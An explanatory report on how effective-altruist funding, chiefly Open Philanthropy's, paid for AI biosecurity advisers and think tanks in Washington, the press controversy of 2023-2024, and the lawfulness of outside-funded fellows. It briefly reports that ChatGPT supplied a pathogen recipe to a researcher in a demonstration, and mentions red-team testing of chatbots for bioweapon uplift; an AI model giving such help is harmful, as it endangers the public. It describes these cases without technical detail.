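# Press scrutiny of effective-altruist funding behind AI biosecurity experts in Washington

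## Who were the AI biosecurity experts in Washington, and who paid for their work?

AI biosecurity is a small policy field whose specialists study AI biorisk, the risk that AI systems help someone make or use a biological weapon, and advise governments and companies on how to reduce it. Washington first took a serious interest in the subject between about 2022 and 2024. During that period, many of the specialists advising Congress and federal agencies got at least part of their salaries or research budgets from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. In 2023 and 2024, reporters, led by the news outlet Politico, drew wide attention to the connection, and people then disputed whether experts with such funding could count as neutral.

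### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers and professional charity evaluators. Much of its early giving went to global health, where a donor can estimate what it costs to save a life. Part of the movement then began to prioritize preventing global catastrophes. They argued from expected value that an event that could kill a large share of humanity would be so bad that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a lot of money, and very few donors were spending any on prevention.

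Open Philanthropy names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who chairs the organisation, as its main funders. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, created Open Philanthropy with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's staff find and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually pays for them, so the same grant often appears in both organisations' published lists. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, lists the foundation's assets as $7.94 billion in 2024 and its expenses that year as $377 million. Open Philanthropy also recommends AI grants to more than twenty other philanthropists, each of whom gives far less to the cause. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

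Open Philanthropy ran pandemic prevention and AI safety as two branches of one programme on global catastrophic risks, alongside its work on global health and farm animals. In biology, the foundation feared that advances in biotechnology, and wider access to it, might make it technically easier to unleash a pandemic. Longterm Wiki's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine — International Meeting on Governance* reproduces the description of an early grant to the US National Academies, in which the foundation gave that reason. In AI, the worries extended to human extinction caused by "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. AI biorisk falls under both branches, and both funded people who worked on it.

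Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity work, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance, appear throughout the grant records. In the spring of 2023, an Open Philanthropy newsletter announced Muehlhauser's list of 12 tentative policy ideas for reducing existential risk from AI.

### Why officials looked outside government

A general-purpose chatbot might help a person with little training find and understand dangerous biological information. Specialised design tools, trained on gene and protein data, might extend what a skilled scientist can do. Both concerns depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet and other existing sources. In 2023 nobody had measured uplift well. Sceptics pointed out that making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials, which a chatbot cannot provide.

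Judging such a question requires knowledge of both machine learning and biology, and the government employed few people with both. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, fewer than 1% of people who finish a PhD in AI go into government, where hiring is slow and pay is far below industry's. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was arguing for funding a talent programme, so it had reason to stress the shortage. But politicians of both parties were saying much the same. Founders Pledge quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who served a Democratic president, as describing the government as "constantly playing catch-up".

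At one hearing, on 22 June 2023, the House science committee took evidence from five witnesses, whose statements are in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two of them led organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy: Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, and Dewey Murdick, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other three were a venture capitalist, the head of the open-source AI company Hugging Face and a Harvard fellow who had run AI ethics teams in industry. Matheny told the committee that a major accident or misuse could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. His proposals included having companies report very large training runs, such as those above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. His opening remarks were about AI safety broadly and did not mention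 biological weapons.

### The specialists and their employers

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force after the Second World War and still earns most of its income from government contracts. Matheny became its president in 2022. He had earlier directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the Georgetown centre and worked on technology and national security in the White House. Under him, RAND opened the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. Jeff Alstott, who had also worked at IARPA and in the White House, ran the first. Sella Nevo, a computer scientist who had led flood forecasting at Google, ran the second, which works on biological threats. It is named after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons. RAND has since built on both centres' work to create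 a single Center on AI, Security, and Technology, whose research areas include the overlap of AI and biotechnology.

The Georgetown centre, CSET, is the older connection. Open Philanthropy paid to launch it in January 2019, and the foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why. Its staff thought officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and they wanted policymakers to have better advice on both. They also trusted Matheny, whom they described as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and as broadly sharing their interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Helen Toner, one of the founding team, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The others came mostly from intelligence, defence and the law, and included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former chief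 judge of the military appeals court.

In the same document, Open Philanthropy listed among the grant's risks that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI, which complicates the idea that the funder was simply buying regulation. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and the foundation gave CSET another $38.92 million that August. When CSET announced the new money, it said that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

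Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist on CSET's launch team, started the programme that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute pays the salaries of technology specialists, called fellows, who work in government offices, Congress or think tanks. Zwetsloot explained the arrangement in a Chronicle of Philanthropy interview, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, talk to possible hosts until both sides find a match, and then work full time for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own at first, so Open Philanthropy ran the first round under its own name, though he said he managed it independently.

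That first class, in 2022, had 15 members. According to Open Philanthropy, five worked in government: two in the Senate and one each at the Pentagon, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits, including Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Not all of them worked on biology or catastrophic risk. Zwetsloot's example of a success was a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks. The institute's board also extended beyond effective altruism. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first administration, as a member.

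Two other organizations supplied biological expertise. SecureBio, a nonprofit formed around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist Kevin Esvelt, works on early detection of new pathogens and on policy against catastrophic pandemics. Its staff also test AI models on virology. D. A. Henderson, who had led the global campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998, long before Open Philanthropy existed. Open Philanthropy later became one of the center's major supporters. Two of the 15 fellows of 2022 worked at the center.

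### What the grants were for

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* give the terms of the two 2023 gifts that later drew the most attention. Matheny could spend both at his discretion, and he chose the stated uses afterwards. A third gift, of $14 million, came from the biosecurity budget on the same terms. It probably funded the Meselson Center, since the purpose fits, but Open Philanthropy neither names the centre nor dates the gift.

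CSET received three grants totaling $101.92 million. The founding grant was the largest. Open Philanthropy then added $8 million, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records the third. CSET put the third grant at $42 million, slightly above the figure in the funder's list, and its total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

Horizon's $2.9 million grant, usually described as a seed grant, went to the 2022 fellows and some of their hosts and covered the programme's costs. The institute received its main support as a separate body later. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on tax filings, shows $11.8 million for the institute in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists SecureBio's largest grant and three others, which bring its total to about $9.4 million.

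| Recipient | Amount | Date | Budget | Stated purpose | Who decided the spending | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55,000,000 over five years | January 2019 | AI | Launch of the think tank | CSET, within Georgetown | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | $8,000,000 | January 2021 | AI | General support, particularly for work on AI and security | CSET | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | August 2021 | AI | General support, particularly for work on AI and security | CSET | Good Ventures |
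| RAND | $5,500,000 | April 2023 | AI | Technology policy training; a research fund | Matheny | Good Ventures |
| RAND | $10,500,000 | October 2023 | AI | Training; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre; a research fund | Matheny | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | $14,000,000 | Not stated | Biosecurity | Policy and technical research; training of specialists | Matheny | Open Philanthropy |
| SecureBio | $4,000,000 over three years | November 2024 | Biosecurity | General support | SecureBio | Open Philanthropy |
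| Fellows of 2022 and some hosts | $2,869,940 | January 2022 | AI and biosecurity | First class of the fellowship | Open Philanthropy, with Zwetsloot running the programme | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon Institute | $11,837,990 | 2023 | Not stated | General support | Horizon | Grantable |

None of this shows how much money went to AI biorisk alone. The stated purposes of the AI gifts to RAND do not include biological weapons, and the description of the biosecurity gift does not mention AI. Either source could have paid for a RAND study of chatbots and pathogens.

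Matheny had discretion over the RAND money, so Open Philanthropy did not commission particular studies or specify what they should find. But the foundation had chosen him to direct the money, and it wrote of the April 2023 gift that his earlier work had impressed it. A donor has less need to attach conditions when it already agrees with the grantee about what matters.

The gifts continued after the controversy began. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million for training and research and a separate $5 million. It also gave $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center, on a date it specifies only as after July 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. All four gifts again let Matheny decide how to use the money.

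These sums are moderate next to the donors' total giving. Good Ventures made 464 grants worth $357.5 million in 2023, and its payments to CSET, Horizon and RAND listed for that year come to about 11% of that amount. The recipients relied on this money to very different degrees. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder and Horizon's first. Its gifts were a small part of RAND's budget, which came mostly from government, but they mattered much more to the RAND centres that worked on AI and biology, where donors supported much of the research.

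### The donors' ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy's connection with the AI industry began in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a pure nonprofit. The foundation received no shares. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work.

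Open Philanthropy did disclose some personal ties. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation stopped publishing such disclosures by default a few months later because some of them intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees.

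The Amodeis left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz invested in the company's first funding round that year, which raised $124 million and was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Unlike the OpenAI grant, this investment gave the foundation's main donor a personal stake in an AI developer, which he held until he transferred it in 2025. The stake amounts to a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, a private interest that could improperly affect judgement, whether or not it does. It is less obvious whether the stake would favour strict rules on dangerous capabilities, which would cost Anthropic money but might cost smaller rivals and open-source developers more.

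Matheny also had a link to Anthropic, which named him in September 2023 as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect part of Anthropic's board, and its trustees hold no shares in the company. Matheny was a trustee when RAND received the $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy that October. He stepped down in December 2023, and Anthropic said this was to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

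### Specialists with other funders

Open Philanthropy paid for only part of the field. Federal health agencies and national laboratories employ biodefence scientists with public money, and AI companies pay for tests of their own models. Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy funded largely by government contracts, tested Anthropic's chatbot for biological risks in 2023. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, briefed officials on the danger.

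Several grantees also had other donors. CSET credits the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. Horizon's supporters in 2023 included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon's largest recorded gifts by 2024 as $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for donors whose names need not appear in the filings, so the records don't show how diversified Horizon's funding was.

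It is hard to find a private nonprofit specialising in biosecurity that Open Philanthropy did not support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, reported $6 million from Open Philanthropy in an announcement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. It also reported $250,000 from the Gates Foundation for an index of countries' readiness for epidemics. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials from both parties, received $4.6 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy says it also gave Stanford University $198,000 for a biosecurity workshop that congressional staff attended. A congressional office that wanted a second opinion from outside government and industry would quite often have turned to another group that Open Philanthropy funded.

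## What did the press report in 2023 and 2024?

Politico began its coverage on 13 October 2023 with an article on Horizon fellows in Congress. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote about RAND in December and about lobbying in February 2024. Other outlets soon covered the story, and some added claims of their own, which often had weaker support than the facts they repeated. The descriptions of Politico's articles below are based on other outlets' accounts, official letters and replies, not on the articles themselves.

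### The fellows in Congress

The October article centred on a list of placements. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised it four days later in Fortune's AI newsletter. By Lazzaro's account, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI. His three chief partners, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed licensing AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

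Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two committees that help write AI rules, House Science and Senate Commerce. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, listed the same agencies and committees but described the fellows as "current and former", so they may not all have worked there at the same time.

Much of this was already public. Horizon named its fellows on its website, and in August 2023 it announced on social media that a new class was starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of the first class a year earlier. Lazzaro's statement that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence therefore goes too far, at least as a description of the fellowship. Politico added the question of whether the placements were acceptable given the funder's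 other interests.

In a passage that Lazzaro quotes, Politico described the fellows as "closely tied to a powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would bind technology firms. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest, since the foundation and its main donor had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. He also made the larger claim that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress. However, Horizon, not an AI company, paid the fellows. The evidence for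 an industry link was one fellow's previous job, the foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

### The argument over licensing

Politico's sources disagreed most sharply about licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release the most capable models. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, told Politico that only some companies could cope with such a regime. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes her as saying that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". By this reasoning, the fellowship would serve AI companies even if every fellow sincerely feared a catastrophe, because the licensing they favoured would keep competitors out.

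Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, wrote that rules for the most powerful models would put costs on companies that already had vast resources and would spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Politico contrasted this with the view of Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. He thought that any limit on who may do risky work would favour today's leading companies, and he summed up what Open Philanthropy's allies were telling lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's message board, preserves the exchange under the title *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*.

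Both sides could be right about different firms. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would not affect a small start-up, as Levine said. It would raise costs for a growing company that wants to cross the threshold and compete with OpenAI, which is closer to Raji's worry. But their disagreement over what licensing would do is little evidence of what the fellows did. Neither Lazzaro nor the Daily Caller News Foundation cites a memo, an amendment or a draft bill in which a fellow argued for licensing. Both inferred an effect on legislation from the fellows' documented placements.

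Several readers on the forum thought Politico had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. But one wrote that a conflict-of-interest complaint about Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and marriages was "a very reasonable thing to say", even though he believed the foundation had tried not to manipulate the fellows.

### How the story changed in the retelling

The article appealed to both the left and the right. On the day it appeared, TYT (2023), a progressive online news programme, told viewers that Open Philanthropy was funding a dozen fellows "in key congressional offices", but Lazzaro's count of more than a dozen had also included fellows at agencies and think tanks. The Daily Caller News Foundation presented the same network as left-wing, citing Moskovitz and Tuna's overwhelmingly Democratic donations, although two of the four senators it named as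 having fellows were Republicans. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a fundraising effort for Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded.

Lazzaro placed the fellowship in a longer history of corporate lobbying. She wrote that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, and that the fellows showed "Silicon Valley forces" working on officials from the inside. The comparison holds only if a foundation funded by a technology billionaire wants what technology companies want, which may sometimes be true. But those companies were lobbying for their own products, and Open Philanthropy had no products to sell. Lazzaro therefore needed to argue that their aims matched, and she offered only the links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

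This coverage hardly mentioned biology. Neither Lazzaro nor the Daily Caller News Foundation brought it up, and readers who learned of the programme from these retellings would have taken it for an AI project only. The fellowship had in fact covered biology from the start. Open Philanthropy had described its first 15 fellows as working on "AI or biosecurity policy". One of them, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, came from the National Academies' health policy staff and went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as a biosecurity fellow. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2023 that most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, and that only one focused on space.

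### RAND and the executive order

Politico's second large article, published in mid-December 2023, concerned Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden had signed on 30 October. Section 4 of the order, on safety and security, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, including how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. It also instructed agencies to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons and to strengthen the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a would-be attacker might buy.

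Politico reported that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order. The most specific account is in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. Jeff Alstott held the title of senior information scientist. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner later quoted his remarks.

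It is harder to tell how much of the order RAND wrote. Cruz reported that a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents". The best-supported account falls between these two, with RAND's staff sending the White House written text and White House staff deciding what to do with it. None of these accounts compares a RAND draft with the order line by line, which would show how much of the draft survived.

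Politico reported more than $15 million in discretionary grants during 2023, which is consistent with Open Philanthropy's two gifts that year. DailyAI described the money as meant for AI and biosecurity, but both gifts came from the AI budget.

Critics inferred from the money and the drafting that effective altruism was steering RAND's research. DailyAI reported that they worried RAND might neglect immediate harms such as racial bias and copyright infringement. It also said that a focus on distant dangers might serve large technology companies by drawing attention away from the harms their products already cause. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday answered that RAND's business was to do research and share it with policymakers.

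DailyAI listed biological weapons among the "long-term existential risks" that the movement emphasises, and contrasted these with immediate, practical problems. The biological argument doesn't fit this division well. An engineered pandemic could be an existential risk, but a chatbot that helped a terrorist make even a modest weapon would endanger people alive now, and the specialists who warned of it were talking about the next few years. A critic could reasonably reply that they had overstated the danger, but that is a dispute about evidence, which calling the concern long-term doesn't settle.

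### The VentureBeat reporter's second article

The clearest case of a journalist changing her mind about an expert's neutrality occurred in the same week. On Friday 15 December 2023, VentureBeat, a technology news site, published an article on why AI companies and think tanks were so worried about the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The reporter considered the piece a "slam-dunk". She had interviewed Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, as well as Sella Nevo of the Meselson Center and Dan Lahav, who had written a new RAND report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*, with three others.

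Nevo told the reporter that within two years AI models might plausibly matter a great deal for national security, for instance because malicious people could use them to develop biological weapons. She presented him as an expert from a respected think tank. The article did not say who had funded his centre or what connections he had to effective altruism.

A day later she read Politico on RAND, and after "a long sigh" she began searching the web and the Effective Altruism Forum. The following week she published a second article, in which she wrote that she had at least partly "missed the story". She listed what she had not known, or had forgotten:

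- Open Philanthropy was among the donors whose gifts to RAND had paid for both the Meselson Center and the report on model weights.
- Matheny, another of the report's authors, was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- Nevo had a profile on an effective-altruist networking site, where he said he was "excited about almost anything EA-related".
- Clinton had spoken at an EA-funded forum on information security and helped run a book club on the subject for people who considered themselves aligned with the movement.
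- 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from within the movement, was recommending AI security as possibly some of the highest-impact work a person could do.

She concluded that all five RAND authors were "strongly connected" to the movement. She quoted Nevo's profile, and Politico had called Matheny and Alstott well-known effective altruists, but she gave no specific evidence for Lahav or the fifth author, Ajay Karpur.

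Nevo told her the overlap should not surprise anyone. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had spent years in the field would probably have met them. He called Politico's article "conspiratorial". He said that neither he nor his centre had taken a direct part in the executive order or known about it, and that the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from companies on protecting weights months before the RAND report. He allowed that his centre's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order, but did not say which. He listed the centre's subjects as hazardous research, the detection of unknown pathogens, DNA synthesis screening and the overlap of AI with biology. The order had provisions on the last two.

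The reporter asked whether it matters what AI security experts believe if the country is short of them. She thought it did, because the public could not judge policy that would last for decades without knowing who was behind it. An unnamed policy expert had told her that people in Washington were mistaken not to think of AI as a field with ideological agendas. The reporter did not find an error in the RAND report or say that the funding had changed its advice.

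Her first article presented Anthropic's security chief and RAND's researchers as independent sources of the same warning, even though RAND's president helped oversee Anthropic and the two groups shared a social circle. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. A cybersecurity specialist with no tie to either might still have given the same warning, but the reporter did not look for one for her second article.

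### From lobbying to "doomers"

On 23 February 2024 Politico reported on lobbying in an article headlined *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying*. Lobbyists argue openly for a client's position, unlike fellows, who work for the office that hosts them and are supposed to serve its interests. Cruz later cited the article for a description of Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. That description is backwards, because the foundation and its main donor put money into the companies, and neither company funds the foundation.

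The New York Post followed on 8 March with an article about placements in the White House. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* provided fuller evidence on that subject from government records released under freedom-of-information law. Ben Buchanan, who had taken leave from Georgetown to advise on AI in the White House, told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff.

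The Daily Beast made the strongest claims, in a mid-March 2024 article describing "new age ideologues" who believed that AI would become conscious and wipe out humanity, and who were gaining influence over US policy. Few people in the field base their arguments on consciousness. They usually fear a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, whether or not it feels anything. The article put Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND at $25 million, which matches neither the $16 million total for the two 2023 gifts nor the $30 million total with the biosecurity gift included.

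Much of the case rested on association. The State Department had paid $250,000 for a report that compared the threat from AI to nuclear weapons and suggested jail terms for unauthorised development. The Daily Beast connected the report to effective altruism because one author, Edouard Harris, had posted for years on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and had once worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of advanced AI. Harris denied being an effective altruist. The writer also cited Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's estimate of a 15% chance that AI would wipe out humanity as a sign of the movement's reach.

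Paul Christiano was a stronger example. The Commerce Department was bringing him into the government's new AI Safety Institute. He was a leading safety researcher who had once advised Open Philanthropy and had open ties to the movement. Even in his case, the article described his background and beliefs and left readers to infer how he would do the job.

An editor's note corrected the original claim that RAND had drafted the executive order. The revised text says that RAND "heavily shaped" the order and helped consult on it. Within three months, the claim had grown from RAND writing substantial drafts of some provisions to RAND drafting the whole order.

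A common charge in the coverage was that a funded expert speaks for the funder or its movement while appearing independent. "Proxy charge" is this report's shorthand for that claim. None of these outlets called the experts "EA proxies", so the wording should not be attributed to any critic.

### Critics and witnesses from biosecurity

The critics named in these accounts were two computer scientists, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, and Stretton, who worked on government ethics. None specialised in biosecurity. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, had criticised Open Philanthropy by name in 2019, before chatbots were an issue. She wrote that heavy spending on one kind of biological risk might "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking", according to extracts in a forum post that shares her article's title, *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity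 field to focus on the wrong risks?*. She considered global catastrophes among the least likely biological dangers, and argued that the foundation was drawing experienced researchers away from accidents, negligence and natural disease. She also objected that it had become powerful in international biosecurity policy faster than scholars could examine its effects.

The person who posted the extracts had heard something similar but milder from biosecurity researchers, who were glad to have a major new funder but uneasy about the sudden change in which research could most easily get money. Other readers replied that all funders, including governments, influence a field's direction, and that voters give politicians little reason to plan for rare disasters. Lentzos's criticism is closer to the biology than anything in the accounts of Politico's articles. It concerns which questions researchers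 pursue, and it doesn't depend on anyone having hidden a connection or wanting to help an AI company.

By the summer of 2024, reporters could cover warnings about AI and biological weapons as news without mentioning the funding dispute. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), published on 2 August, opens with Rocco Casagrande entering the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He carried a black box, slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might have started a pandemic if correctly assembled. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. The opening identifies Casagrande as a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector but does not mention who funded his work.

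Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific* records a grant of $2 million over three years to Rocco Casagrande's firm, awarded in May 2020 for research on laboratory safety. Because the grant was not for work on AI, it is weak evidence of any influence over the briefing. Gryphon's work for the AI industry was more closely related. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that the firm had been working with the developers of leading language models since February 2023, running controlled experiments and attacking the models to find weaknesses.

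MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a 2026 newspaper report, credits the box demonstration to Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio, another of Open Philanthropy's grantees. Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen, put the separate pieces into test tubes and gave the box to a colleague, who took it to a White House meeting on biological risks in 2023. Esvelt has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. A reporter who applied the VentureBeat writer's later standard would have mentioned these connections, and would probably also have asked the more basic question of how much of the recipe Esvelt could have found without the chatbot.

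## Was it lawful and disclosed for outside groups to pay these advisers?

Outside groups could lawfully pay these advisers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and the House and Senate admit fellows paid by outside groups under their own ethics rules. Neither set of rules required anyone to disclose who funded the organisation that paid the salary.

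### How an agency borrows an adviser

The agency first checks that the organization lending the adviser qualifies. Universities, state, local and tribal governments, and federally funded research centres all qualify, and RAND runs several of these centres. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* also admits a nonprofit if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research or similar services to governments or universities "concerned with public management". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires the nonprofit to submit its articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax-exemption letter and anything else that shows it does such work. The nonprofit does not have to list its donors. One agency's approval is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it.

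The person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. A professor easily meets this requirement, but it is harder for the Horizon Institute to meet because it recruits people in order to place them after about ten weeks of training. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon used the Act but did not explain how agencies applied the requirement to Horizon's fellows.

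The agency, the lender and the employee then sign a written agreement before the work starts. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), says the agreement should cover the assignment's goals, supervision, the split of costs and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Almost everyone comes on "detail", which means they stay on the lender's payroll.

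The agency may repay the lender for all, some or none of the salary. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 53 agreements at four agencies and found that the agencies usually repaid all or most of the cost. The Energy Department wanted lenders to pay at least 15%, while NASA dropped a similar goal because most of the universities it worked with could not afford to share costs. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that lenders rarely paid the whole salary.

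Section 209 of title 18, a criminal statute, forbids executive-branch employees, including borrowed staff, to take a salary from outside the government for their government work. But Robert Cusick, then director of the Office of Government Ethics, wrote in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (2006) that the Act authorises the lender to pay the staff it lends. Justice Department lawyers had informally advised his office that section 209 could not forbid what the Act expressly allowed.

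The other ethics laws apply to borrowed staff much as they do to permanent employees. Borrowed advisers may not represent their lender before the government. Section 208 bars them from working on any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their lender's, unless the agency grants a waiver. For example, a Georgetown professor on loan to an agency could not recommend Georgetown for a research contract.

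Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, does not cover the finances of donors to the organization that lends an adviser to the government. Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic would not, by itself, have barred an employee of Georgetown or Horizon from working on rules that affected Anthropic. Much of the argument over these advisers is about this kind of indirect tie.

Borrowed advisers in some posts must file a public report of their finances. Cusick noted that people with ad hoc duties on a single project don't have to file one, though the agency may require a confidential report. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they screened borrowed staff for financial conflicts the same way they screened permanent employees.

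### The missing records

No one in government knew how many people were working under the Act. OPM stopped collecting the agreements in 1997, and agencies do not have to report people on detail to its personnel database. When GAO compared records for fiscal year 2016 to June 2019, the Energy Department counted 53 people who had come in under the programme, but OPM's database listed one. GAO asked OPM to start collecting complete figures, but OPM refused, arguing that this would burden agencies and discourage them from using the programme.

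The agencies themselves mostly kept accurate records, although the Defense Department could not account for some of its components. An outsider therefore had to guess which agency held the papers and ask for them. Feathers (2022), in *IPA mobility program agreements*, filed a freedom-of-information request for every certification application one agency had received since 2017. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz complained that the lack of reporting let agencies avoid oversight.

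The weak record-keeping is much older than the dispute over AI. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) found that the programme no longer emphasised exchanges between levels of government and suggested that Congress clarify its purpose, but Congress did not act. The programme was also small, with borrowed staff making up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the four agencies in the 2022 review.

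### Who paid Ben Buchanan?

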